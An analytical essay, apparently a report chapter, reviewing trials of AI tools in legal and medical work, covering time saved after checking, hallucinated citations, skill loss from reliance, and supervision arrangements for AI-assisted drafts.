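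Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested two AI tools from 2024 in a randomised trial with 127 law students in Minnesota and Michigan. Vincent AI is a legal tool with retrieval, and OpenAI's o1-preview is a general model that works through a problem before it answers. Each student did two tasks with Vincent, two with o1-preview and two without AI, according to Needham (2025), in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*. The six tasks included an email to a client, a legal memo, a contract and the analysis of a complaint.

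AI raised the students' productivity by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks. The 2025 preprint of *AI-Powered Lawyering* gave different figures, 38% to 115% for Vincent and 34% to 140% for o1-preview. LawNext's coverage of the preprint reports smaller savings in time, 14% to 37% for Vincent and 12% to 28% for o1-preview. A 37% cut in time raises output per hour by only 59%, so the productivity figures presumably also include improvements in quality.

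The quality of the work improved in four of the six tasks, by 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent. The gains were mainly in clarity, organisation and professionalism, though o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis in three tasks. Neither tool improved the contract. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports an earlier trial in which 60 law students did four tasks with or without GPT-4. GPT-4 cut their time by 12% to 32% but hardly changed the quality of their work.

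The preprint reports 11 hallucinations in the work done with o1-preview. The work done with Vincent had 3, about as many as the work done without AI. If every student finished, each condition produced 254 assignments, so hallucinations were rare in all three.

The reported times cover whole assignments, so they should include any checking the students did before handing in their work, but they don't show how much of the time went on checking. Some hallucinations remained, so the checking clearly wasn't always enough to satisfy a court. The students also had less reason to check than practising lawyers, whose opponents may look up their citations and who can lose their licences. An assignment without hallucinations may have been well checked, or the tool may have made none.

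In *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* (Insurance Thought Leadership, 2026), Schwarcz accepts that reviewing and correcting AI-assisted work has often been slower than doing the work directly, but he thinks the new evidence favours AI. The trial shows that students with these tools could produce better work in less time, but not that a lawyer could read every authority and still finish sooner.

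### A break-even calculation

In a hypothetical example, a lawyer takes 120 minutes to write a memo unaided. With a chatbot, she spends 40 minutes drafting it and 60 checking the ten authorities it cites, which saves her 20 minutes, or 17%. That is towards the lower end of the savings in the trial.

Suppose 15% of the chatbot's drafts contain a serious error that leads to a loss of 600 minutes if she misses it. If she catches 80% of these errors, she misses one in 3% of her memos, for an expected loss of 18 minutes per memo. When she works unaided, she has a 2% risk of the same loss, or 12 minutes on average. The chatbot therefore adds 6 minutes of expected loss, and she is still 14 minutes ahead. If she catches only 50% of the errors, the expected loss is 45 minutes and she is 13 minutes behind.

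In general, let *t* be the time saved after checking, *c* the cost of a missed error, *q* the share of drafts with a serious error, *d* the share of those errors that she catches, and *u* the risk in unaided work. Then

$$\text{net gain} = t - c\,[\,q(1-d) - u\,]$$

| Check | Time saved | Expected loss with AI | Expected loss unaided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of errors | 20 | 18 | 12 | 14 |
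| Catches about 64% | 20 | 32 | 12 | 0 |
| Catches 50% | 20 | 45 | 12 | −13 |
| No check | 80 | 90 | 12 | 2 |

Here, skipping the check saves slightly more time than doing one that catches half the errors, which takes 60 minutes and prevents an average loss of only 45. That doesn't justify skipping it, because courts require lawyers to check, and the 600 minutes counted for each missed error may leave out much of the harm to the client. If each missed error lost 6,000 minutes, a lawyer who skipped the check would be 700 minutes behind on average.

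The share of errors she catches matters most, especially when the stakes are high. If a missed error costs 600 minutes, catching another ten percentage points of the errors is worth 9 minutes per memo. If it costs 6,000, the same improvement is worth 90 minutes, far more than the 20 she saved. When errors are extremely expensive, the time saved hardly counts, and the chatbot is worth using only if the checked draft is at least as safe as unaided work:

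$$0.15 \times (1-d) \le 0.02$$

A lawyer would have to catch about 87% of the chatbot's errors to keep her risk no higher than it is without the chatbot, and most groups of doctors in the experiments described earlier did worse than that. This is a better argument for restraint in serious work than the claim that important work takes longer to check. But a lawyer who catches 95% of the errors lowers her risk by using the chatbot, so her net gain rises with the stakes, from 27.5 minutes per memo when an error wastes 600 minutes to 95 minutes when it wastes 6,000.

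Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses a similar calculation to find how expensive a missed error would have to be to cancel the time saved:

$$\text{break-even cost} = \frac{\text{time saved per task}}{\text{extra missed errors per task}}$$

For the lawyer who catches 80% of the errors, this is 20/0.01, or 2,000 minutes. If she catches 50%, it is 20/0.055, or about 364 minutes.

Lijo applies the formula to an experiment in which management consultants used GPT-4 on a task that the researchers had chosen because the model handled it badly. Consultants with GPT-4 and an overview of prompting finished 11.5 minutes (30%) sooner than those without AI, but only 60.0% of them got the right answer, compared with 84.5% of those without AI. GPT-4 was therefore worth using only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes.

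### Cheap and expensive checks

Lijo also has a theory of how much people should check. He assumes that people are more likely to find an error the longer they look, but that each extra minute helps less. Under these assumptions, someone who weighs checking time against the harm from a missed error will check less as a chatbot improves. The finished work will contain about as many errors as before, until the chatbot is so reliable that checking is no longer worth the time. Making checks easier can reduce both the errors and the combined burden of checking time and missed errors. Lijo has tested parts of this theory on an AI reviewer but not on people.

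Checking is quickest when the user already has the material that the answer should match. A lawyer can compare a summary with the contract, and a doctor can compare a note with what she remembers of the visit. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But reviewers may still miss omissions.

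Legal research takes longer to check, and newer models may be adding to that time. *Who Checks the Citations?* found that newer versions of ChatGPT put more citations in each document and relied on less well-known cases. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had been cited more than 500 times elsewhere, compared with 105 times for one version of GPT-4o. If the memo in the example had 15 authorities instead of ten, the check would take 90 minutes and the lawyer would lose 10 minutes overall, before counting any errors. Some American lawyers have told courts that they lacked the time to check.

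The cost of checking also depends on access to the cases. Canadians can look up judgments for free on CanLII, while the American federal system charges by the page and commercial databases can charge up to $100 per search.

Software can narrow the search, but its false alarms take time to rule out. In the same study, a checker built on GPT-5 found 84.4% of the planted errors, but about 59% of the passages it flagged were false alarms. For one that used Claude Opus 4.8, 24% of the flagged passages were false alarms, but it found only 62.8% of the errors. The researchers had planted errors in half of the excerpts from real briefs, so false alarms would probably make up a larger share of the flagged passages in ordinary documents with fewer errors.

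A lawyer could also save time with a spot check, but according to *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026), this is least informative for long documents with few errors. If a document contains one false statement and she checks five statements at random, she has a 25% chance of finding it when the document has 20 statements, but only a 5% chance when it has 100.

### Notes and messages in medicine

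Medical software can record when a doctor opens, edits and sends a document, so researchers can time reading and writing separately. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues did this at a Dutch hospital from March to June 2024 (*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 2025). For each of 919 messages, clinicians could start from a GPT-4 draft or a blank reply.

Clinicians typically spent 74 seconds writing when they kept a meaningful part of the draft, compared with 88 when they started with a blank reply. But with a draft they took 53 seconds to start writing, instead of 34, presumably because they had to read it first. The total was 153 seconds with a draft and 157 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. The clinicians chose when to use a draft, so they may have used drafts for different kinds of messages. Their replies were also longer with a draft, typically 54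 words instead of 34.

Other hospitals have had similar results with drafted messages. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with 162 clinicians in which reading and writing times didn't change, and a randomised study in which physicians spent longer reading and replied no faster. The clinicians in the pilot still reported less exhaustion and a lighter workload, so drafts may help even when they don't save time.

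*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) reports a small randomised trial in Kyoto that measured both time and quality. In early 2025, 17 physicians wrote discharge summaries and referrals for six simulated eye patients. Some edited drafts from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, while the others wrote from scratch. The drafts saved 59 seconds per summary but added 53 seconds per referral, and neither difference was statistically significant. A referral took only about three minutes to write from scratch, so a draft couldn't save much writing time. The edited drafts were better than the physicians' own documents in most respects. Unedited drafts took the least time but were the lowest in quality.

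AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, have done better at saving time. In *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues compared 1,809 clinicians who had a scribe with 6,772 who didn't, at five American institutions between 2023 and 2025. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, the scribes were associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation, a 10% reduction, and 13 fewer minutes in the record system overall. Clinicians who used them for at least half their visits saved 27 minutes of documentation. Work outside normal hours didn't fall significantly.

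Most of these clinicians had chosen to use a scribe, so others might save less. The study's main outcomes were time and the number of visits, so some of the saving may have come from clinicians reading the drafts too quickly.

Two studies of AI scribes in emergency departments had different results. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports a saving of 73 seconds per patient, or 28%. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* compared notes by the same clinicians with and without AI and found no significant difference in editing time, which was about 19 minutes either way. The clinicians finished the AI-assisted notes hours earlier, because they started them sooner.

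A meta-analysis, *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden*, combined 17 studies that counted the time clinicians spent on review and editing. On average, AI reduced documentation time by about 0.7 standard deviations. But the results varied widely, and their pattern suggests that some studies with less favourable results may not have been published. Only one of the 17, a study of patient messages, found no significant saving.

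### How far the claim holds

The claim that the net value is negligible fits drafted patient messages well, at least with the GPT-4 of 2024. It doesn't fit consultation notes, where clinicians usually saved some time even after editing. In law, the students' results are evidence against the claim for assignments that didn't have to meet a court's standard. The claim is untested for work that must meet that standard, because nobody appears to have timed lawyers who looked up and read every authority.

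AI can improve the work even where it saves no time. In a trial that Lijo cites, physicians with GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case but scored 6.5% higher on reasoning.

Checking may also use up less of the time saved than redoing unusable drafts. *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI study of AI on professional tasks, estimated the savings when an expert reviews a model's output and does the task herself if it isn't good enough. According to Lijo, an average task took an expert 404 minutes, while GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and the review took 109. GPT-5's work was better than the expert's in 39% of cases. If the expert redid the other 61% from scratch, this would add 246 minutes to the average task, more than twice the review time, and the total saving would be 11%.

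That assumption is pessimistic, since an expert can repair many imperfect drafts without starting again. If every draft were usable without changes, she would finish in about 114 minutes instead of 404. Models have improved since GPT-5, so the saving today is probably larger than 11%. But even a perfect, instant draft would take her 109 minutes to review, unless she could check it faster or safely check less of it.

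## What reliance does to learning and skill

A lawyer who saves an hour with a chatbot gets an hour less practice at reading and drafting, which is how she learned to spot a bad argument. If that skill fades, she will catch fewer of the chatbot's errors, and a student who relies on a chatbot may never develop the skill. Several recent trials gave people AI for one task and then tested them without it, with conflicting results.

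### The Minnesota trial

Bednar, Cleveland and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, predicted that law students who began a project with AI would do worse once they lost it, and registered the prediction in advance. In autumn 2025, about 100 second- and third-year students at the University of Minnesota did four tasks on an unfamiliar subject, restrictions that stay attached to personal property when it changes hands. The researchers randomly chose half of them to use Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first task. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* gives the time limits:

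| Task | Time limit | Who used Gemini | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a memo setting out the law from five sources | 75 minutes | The AI group | The AI group did much better and finished sooner |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions from memory | 10 minutes | Nobody | The AI group did no worse |
| Write a memo applying the law to a client's facts | 60 minutes | Nobody | The AI group did better |
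| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | Everyone | Weaker memos improved and stronger ones got worse |

Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* reports that the AI group improved the first memo by 50% to 70%. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, explains in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that these students had instructions to upload the sources, ask Gemini for the rule, read the sources themselves, check the output and ask about anything unclear.

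Schwarcz thinks the AI group did better on the third task because Gemini had helped them understand the law. His evidence is that their advantage disappears when students with equally good first memos are compared. But students could consult their own first memo while writing the second, so the AI group had better notes, which would produce the same pattern even if they understood no more than the others. The multiple-choice test is a better measure of comprehension because students took it without notes. Its results show no sign that AI reduced comprehension, though six questions could easily miss a modest difference.

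A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) objected that 75 minutes was too short for students without AI to absorb the sources. Schwarcz replied that the packet had 12 pages and fewer than 5,000 words, and that these students used 69 minutes on average. At an ordinary reading speed of 250 words a minute, they could have read it once in 20 minutes, so the limit wasn't absurd. But an average so close to the limit suggests that some ran out of time. AI may have helped partly by easing the time pressure, and the benefit could be smaller for students with more time.

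The revision result surprised the researchers, who had expected AI to improve everyone's work. Schwarcz speculates that tired students with 20 minutes left accepted changes that made careful sentences less precise. Some of the decline would have happened anyway. A memo that scores very well has usually had some luck with its grader, so it tends to score lower on a second reading even if it hasn't changed. If two readings of the same memos correlate at 0.8, memos that first scored one standard deviation above the mean will score, on average, only 0.8 standard deviations above it the second time. Weak memos will seem to improve for the same reason. No group revised without AI, so we can't tell how much of the change was due to Gemini.

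### What a single session can't show

The students had at least a year of legal training, and three hours is too short a time to forget how to read a case. The trial measured how well they learned one small area of law. Schwarcz says that his main aim as a teacher is to develop students' ability to learn any area of law, and that there is still no data on how years of AI use affect that ability.

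A chatbot could improve the first and harm the second. Suppose every assignment teaches a student about its subject, and also gives her practice that helps with all later subjects. With invented numbers, her unaided test score after the *n*th assignment might be

$$\text{alone: } 10 + 0.2n \qquad \text{with a chatbot: } 14 + 0.1n$$

With the chatbot, the learner gets better explanations of each subject but half as much practice. After one assignment, she scores 14.1 with the chatbot and 10.2 without it. The scores are equal after 40 assignments, and after 100 she scores 24 with the chatbot and 30 without it. A trial that stopped after the first assignment would correctly show a benefit but not the later loss.

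### Undergraduates a week later

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) describes a spring 2025 experiment with 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. About half could use AI and had a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o. Nobody could use AI in the tests, the last of which took place a week later.

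Students without access to AI scored 56.3% straight afterwards, and those with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher. A week later, the group without access scored 50.0% and the AI group was 3.9 points ahead. If AI made no difference, a gap at least as large as the second one would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the evidence that the benefit lasted is suggestive at best. Cheating was more common in the AI group and may explain some of the first gap, but nobody cheated in the second session.

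Contractor and Reyes also read the chat logs. They classed 61% of the AI users as working with the chatbot, mainly by asking it to explain things, and 9% as having it do the work. The rest mostly did both. Students who had ChatGPT do the work handed in essays that were 1.5 standard deviations better than those of the group without AI. A week later, writing alone, these students did slightly worse than that group.

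That contrast is plausible but fragile, since 9% of the users is only six or seven people. The categories also depend heavily on who sorts the users. For the July 2026 version of Contractor and Reyes' paper, a language model classed 32% of the users as having AI do the work, while a research assistant sorted them for the October version.

### An experiment in which AI did harm

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result from three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Two of the experiments used fraction problems. In the second of these, which was better controlled, 585 participants first took a short test without help. They then practised on 11 problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. GPT-5 already had the solutions, so participants could type "answer?" and get one.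 The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and all participants were given three more problems.

People who had practised with GPT-5 solved 71% of these problems, compared with 77% for the others. The gap was larger in the first experiment (57% against 74%), but there GPT-5 could help weak participants get past the rule meant to exclude them, so the rule worked less well in the AI group. Liu and colleagues fixed this by using the opening test to decide whom to exclude.

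How people used GPT-5 seemed to matter here as well. The 61% who mainly wanted answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. But participants who had GPT-5 available and didn't use it solved 89%. They received no more help than the people without AI, so they were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with. Lower skill or motivation may likewise explain some of the poor result among people who wanted answers. Only the overall gap of six points comes from comparing randomly assigned groups.

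### Why the results differ

The most likely explanation for the different results is what the AI replaced. In the fractions experiment, GPT-5 did the same work that the later test measured, and participants earned nothing for correct answers, so they had little reason to practise. At Middlebury, students could use ChatGPT to write the essay but not to take the test, and each correct answer earned them a ticket in a cash lottery. The Minnesota students could also earn money for good work, and had instructions to read the sources.

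An experiment by Shen and Tamkin counts against another possible explanation, that AI helps people learn new facts but weakens skills they already have. They had 52 software developers learn a programming library that was new to them, and those with AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it, according to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026). The lowest scores came from those who had delegated the work to the AI.

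Better evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign learners to different ways of using the same tool, for example by giving some a version that withholds answers. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. In four, steering learners towards doing their own thinking raised later scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. It made no clear difference in the other two, one of which used only written guidance. That guidance led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but didn't improve their exam results, so telling students to use a chatbot well may not be enough.

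The Middlebury students also had a fixed 35 minutes and little else to do, so those who wrote less spent more time reading. A student at home may spend the saved time on something other than studying. Contractor and Reyes therefore do not conclude that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

### Three months in patent firms

In the longest randomised trial so far, David Autor, an economist at MIT, and six Google researchers recruited 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms and gave some of them an AI drafting assistant for three months. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, reports that drafts written with AI were 0.34 standard deviations better after 10 days and 0.38 better after 90.

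On day 90, everyone also reviewed a patent draft without AI. Senior lawyers who had used the assistant scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than seniors who hadn't, while lawyers with less than seven years' experience gained nothing on average, according to a Korean summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026). Yet while they had AI, the juniors' drafts had improved more than the seniors'. A partner who saw only those drafts could easily have thought the juniors were becoming better lawyers. Autor warns young professionals about this "illusion of competence" in *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

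The result for juniors is much less certain than it sounds. Only 24 of them did the unaided review, and just seven of those had worked without AI. With groups of 7 and 17, the margin of error is roughly

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{7} + \frac{1}{17}} \approx 0.9$$

standard deviations either way. The juniors could have gained as much as the seniors, or lost as much, without the trial detecting it. Almost a third of the lawyers also dropped out, and Google paid for the trial and supplied the tool. What the trial does show is that good work with AI is poor evidence of what a lawyer can do without it.

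### Three kinds of skill loss in medicine

Medical educators distinguish three ways AI could damage a doctor's skill. *Deskilling* means losing a skill she had. *Never-skilling* means failing to acquire it, and some educators cite this as a reason to keep chatbots from beginners. *Mis-skilling* means learning to do the task wrongly. For example, a trainee whose chatbot regularly leaves out the blood tests for giant cell arteritis may come to believe that an elderly patient with a new headache doesn't need them.

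Researchers can detect deskilling by testing the same doctors before and after they start using AI. To detect never-skilling, they need to compare trainees who learned with AI to trainees who learned without it. To detect mis-skilling, they would have to check whether trainees working alone repeat their chatbot's particular mistakes. The trial in which misleading AI explanations made medical students less accurate comes closest to this test, but it didn't check whether the students still held the wrong beliefs later.

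The best-known evidence of deskilling is a study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the live video. In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they found one in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI (22.4%), a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

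A drop of that size could mean missed cancers, but the study can't show that AI caused it. Liu and colleagues classify the study as correlational. It had no comparison centres that went without AI over the same months, so something else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. The number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors were busier. Even with AI, they found adenomas in a smaller share of patients (25.3%) than they had before it was introduced. Either the doctors had lost more skill than the software could make up for, or the patients or working conditions had changed. After only three months, the second explanation seems at least as likely.

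The study also involved software that draws boxes around growths, not a chatbot. A doctor who gets used to the boxes may search the image less carefully. The equivalent with a chatbot would be a doctor who no longer thinks of possible diagnoses before she asks. That could happen, but a study of visual search is weak evidence of how quickly or how often.

There is even less evidence from 2026 on trainees who use chatbots. The experiments described earlier tested whether trainees noticed errors, usually in a single sitting. Nobody appears to have followed medical trainees through months of chatbot use and then tested them without it, so Monnerat's complaint about the lack of direct causal evidence still applies.

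### What this means for students and practitioners

First-year students have the most to lose, but none of these trials tested first-year law or medical students over a whole course. The safest inference is that a student should try what she is learning to do before she asks a chatbot about it. If she is learning to read judgments, she should write her own summary of a case and then ask what she missed. She has less reason to avoid asking a chatbot to explain an unfamiliar word. Despite his own results, Schwarcz bans AI in his first-year classes because he thinks students need the basic skills before they can use it well. The ban is a reasonable precaution, though nobody has shown that it works better than requiring students to try first.

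The Minnesota results apply most directly to an advanced student. She can ask a chatbot for an overview of sources she has in front of her, provided she reads them, and then do the analysis alone. She should be more careful about asking it to polish a finished memo late at night. She should also do some assignments without it, because she can't judge her own ability from work that a chatbot improved. Middlebury students who hadn't used AI in the experiment guessed that it would have raised their later test scores by 25.5 points, more than six times the measured effect.

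Experienced practitioners probably risk less because they have already built the skills, and the senior patent lawyers even seemed to improve. Losing a skill matters less if a reliable tool will always be available to replace it, as with long division. But doctors and lawyers need much of their skill to check the tool, especially for omissions. A sensible precaution is to do a regular share of ordinary cases without the tool and compare the results over time.

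### A long study

A trial that could settle the question for students would run for at least two years at several schools. It would randomly assign first-year students to one of three rules: no AI in the first year, AI only after their own attempt, or AI whenever they like. Every six months, all the students would work without AI on a subject new to them, to test skill rather than remembered facts. They would also correct a flawed AI draft. The researchers would need logs of students' actual AI use, because some would break the rules.

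It would have to be much larger than anything so far. Contractor and Reyes put the average effect in 14 earlier experiments at 0.19 standard deviations in favour of AI. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 between two groups, each would need about

$$\frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.2^2} \approx 390$$

students. If a third dropped out, as in the patent trial, the three groups would need about 1,760 students in total. Good tests at the start would reduce that number.

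The site-by-site introduction suggested earlier for hospital groups would also work for studying practitioners in hospitals or law firms, if researchers tested everyone's unaided work at regular intervals. The sites still waiting for the tool would provide the comparison that the Polish study lacked. Developers would replace their models several times before either study ended, but researchers could still learn whether people who stop practising a task lose the ability to do it.

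## Supervision arrangements for AI-assisted drafts

A doctor or lawyer who has kept her skills still needs time, sources and authority to use them on a chatbot's draft. Her employer controls most of these by deciding who drafts, who checks, who signs and who answers for mistakes. Law firms, hospitals and regulators have tried several arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who drafts | Who checks | Who signs |
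|---|---|---|---|
| One signer | AI | The signer checks everything | The signer |
| Senior and junior | A junior with AI | The junior, then a senior | Usually the senior |
| Item-by-item confirmation | AI prepares a list of items | A clinician checks each item | The clinician |
| Review in stages | AI | Physicians check every case at first, later only a sample | A physician at first, later nobody |
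| Citation software | A lawyer with AI | Software, then the lawyer | The lawyer |

### One signer checks everything

Some American hospitals use software to draft replies to patients' messages, and a doctor then reads, edits and sends each draft. This relies on the doctor noticing any errors in the draft.

Biro and colleagues tested that assumption in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). They asked 20 primary care doctors to answer simulated messages using AI drafts, and planted errors in four of the drafts. Doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the flawed drafts unedited and missed about two-thirds of the errors. The study measured how well doctors caught errors, but because the researchers planted them, it can't be used to estimate how often a current model makes such mistakes.

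Some doctors edited a flawed draft but left the error in, perhaps because they were improving the tone. A hospital therefore can't treat a record of edits as proof that its doctors checked the content.

Doctors seem to be more critical of AI drafts in real clinics. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that, in hospital pilots, clinicians made little use of the drafts and nearly always needed to edit them before sending. That is somewhat reassuring, but doctors keep the drafts that look right to them, and a fluent draft with the wrong dose also looks right. If a clinic sends 10,000 AI-drafted replies a year, 1% of the drafts contain a harmful error and doctors miss two-thirds of those, about 67 harmful replies reach patients each year. Nobody else reads the replies first, and most patients can't tell that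 anything is wrong.

A clinic could have the doctor make her decision before the software drafts a letter, rather than after. She would type the decision in a few words ("stop the tablets, blood test this week") and the software would turn it into a polite letter. She would then check the letter against a decision she had already made, which is easier. But she would save less time, since deciding is often the slow part.

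### A senior reviews a junior's work

Law firms have long relied on more than one reader. Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious Wall Street firm, filed a motion with invented citations even though it had a second reader and rules on AI.

On 18 April 2026, Andrew Dietderich, co-head of Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring group, wrote to Martin Glenn, the chief bankruptcy judge in Manhattan, to apologise for AI errors in an emergency motion in the Prince Global Holdings bankruptcy. The motion contained fabricated or incorrect citations and misquoted authorities, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026). The firm's list of the errors ran to three pages, according to the ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*. Dietderich wrote that people had not followed the firm's "comprehensive policies and training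 requirements" on AI. Mukunda (2026) points out in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype* that a secondary review also failed.

Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* reports that the opposing law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors. This was partly luck, because the motion asked for *ex parte* relief, an order that a judge can make before hearing from the other side. The court could have acted on the false citations before any opponent had read them. Contracts and letters of advice may never reach an opponent.

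It is easy to see why a second review could add so little. Say a junior lawyer misses 40% of a chatbot's errors and a senior, working independently, would also miss 40%. Together they miss only 16%:

$$0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$$

But a senior who assumes that the junior has looked up the cases may read the motion for its argument and open only one citation in five. She then misses 88% of the errors that reach her, and the pair miss 35%. If the junior also relaxes, because a partner will read the motion anyway, and now misses 60%, the pair miss 53%:

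$$0.6 \times 0.88 \approx 0.53$$

In this invented example, two lawyers who rely on each other do worse than the careful junior would have done alone. A firm can prevent this by giving each lawyer a different job and making the junior hand over evidence of their work, such as a copy of every cited page with the relevant passage marked. The senior can then quickly see whether anyone opened the cases.

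Having more lawyers sign an AI-assisted draft doesn't guarantee that its errors will be caught. In February 2026, a federal judge in Kansas fined four lawyers a total of $12,000 for signing papers with fake citations and quotations in a patent case, according to Mealey's *Judge Hits Lawyers With $12,000 In Sanctions For AI Errors* (2026).

Judges have had to decide how to treat a lawyer who signed a brief with little chance to check it. In the United States, an out-of-state lawyer usually has to work with *local counsel*, a lawyer admitted to the court hearing the case. In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct over a brief with AI-generated authorities. The judge issued $3,000 sanctions against only two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third,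 the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors.

That outcome seems fair to him, though it could reward a local counsel for receiving papers too late to read them. The finding that he broke the rules limits this risk, since few lawyers want one on their record. In January, a federal judge in Philadelphia took a similar line in *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSpot.com Inc* (Kearney, 2026), stressing that local lawyers swear to ensure that their out-of-town colleagues follow the court's rules. *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that one lawyer had to pay $4,000 for eight fake citations, and that the judge ordered that lawyer and the local counsel to send the ruling to interested parties. As in *Farris*, where the lawyer had used CoCounsel, the errors came from a leading legal research tool.

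Courts have also begun to expect lawyers to check their opponents' citations. In September 2025, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations but refused to award legal fees to the other side, partly because its lawyers hadn't alerted the court to the fabrications. The ABA Journal reports that courts have since used stronger language about lawyers who fail to notice an opponent's fake cases. Checks by opponents help judges, but a firm can't rely on them to control its own mistakes.

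### Supervising trainees

A supervisor who only corrects a trainee's draft doesn't learn whether the trainee understood it, and may be correcting or praising the chatbot's reasoning. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025), a review article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, cites a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed a language model's wrong answers. It proposes a way of questioning trainees called DEFT-AI, for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and AI recommendation.

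Ochsner's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, a set of slides for medical teachers, sets out the steps. A trainee might, for example, ask a chatbot about a patient with a swollen leg and then propose to treat him for a skin infection.

When a trainee uses a chatbot to help with a diagnosis, the supervisor asks what she herself thinks is wrong with the patient and what she typed into the chatbot. If she didn't mention the patient's recent long flight, the chatbot was less likely to suggest a blood clot.

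*Evidence.* The trainee gives the facts for and against the infection. The supervisor asks whether she opened the sources the chatbot cited and whether she looked anything up independently.

During feedback, the trainee works out where her reasoning differed from the chatbot's and which was right. If they never differed, the supervisor may suspect that she hadn't formed her own view before asking the chatbot.

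*Teaching.* The supervisor explains how to tell a clot from an infection, and also how to check a chatbot's answer to such a question.

*AI recommendation.* The supervisor advises her on how to use the tool safely next time, for example by writing down her own list of possible diagnoses before she consults it.

Ochsner's slides compare the method to the One-Minute Preceptor, a short routine for bedside teaching, and suggest that a teacher could use it on the next ward round without new software. A handout from the allergists' association AAAAI (2026) adapts the method for specialists in training. A supervisor who also wants to read the sources will probably need more than a minute.

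The method also depends on trainees being honest about using AI. Those whose teachers never discuss it tend to use it "badly — and privately", in the words of the slides, and a supervisor can't ask about a prompt she doesn't know exists. She has to make it safe for trainees to admit using a chatbot, which is harder in a department that forbids chatbots.

Abdulnour and colleagues' article is a proposal, but the questions take little time and would have exposed some well-known errors. If Peter LoDuca had asked Steven Schwartz where he found the cases in *Mata*, he would have learned before the judge did that they came from ChatGPT. A trial could test the proposal by questioning some trainees this way for some months and not others, then giving both groups flawed AI advice.

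### The AI prepares and the clinician confirms each item

Medicare, the American public insurance for people aged 65 and over, pays for a yearly wellness visit to plan preventive care. On 25 November 2026, the agency that runs Medicare updated its guidance on what AI may do in this visit. Seugling (2026), in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, gives the list:

| AI may do this, and the clinician reviews it | Medicare doesn't currently accept AI for this |
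|---|---|
| Give the health risk assessment | Cognitive assessment |
| Pull medical histories from the record | Weight, blood pressure and other routine measurements |
| Reconcile medication lists | |
| Give a depression screen | |
| Draft the prevention plan | |

A clinician must also still conduct the visit.

This arrangement assumes that a doctor checks several small items better than one long document. That is plausible, because most of the items have something to check them against. The doctor can compare the medication list with the bottles the patient brought, and ask him about his answers on the depression screen. The form's fixed set of items also makes it obvious when the whole medication list is missing, though not when a single drug is missing from it.

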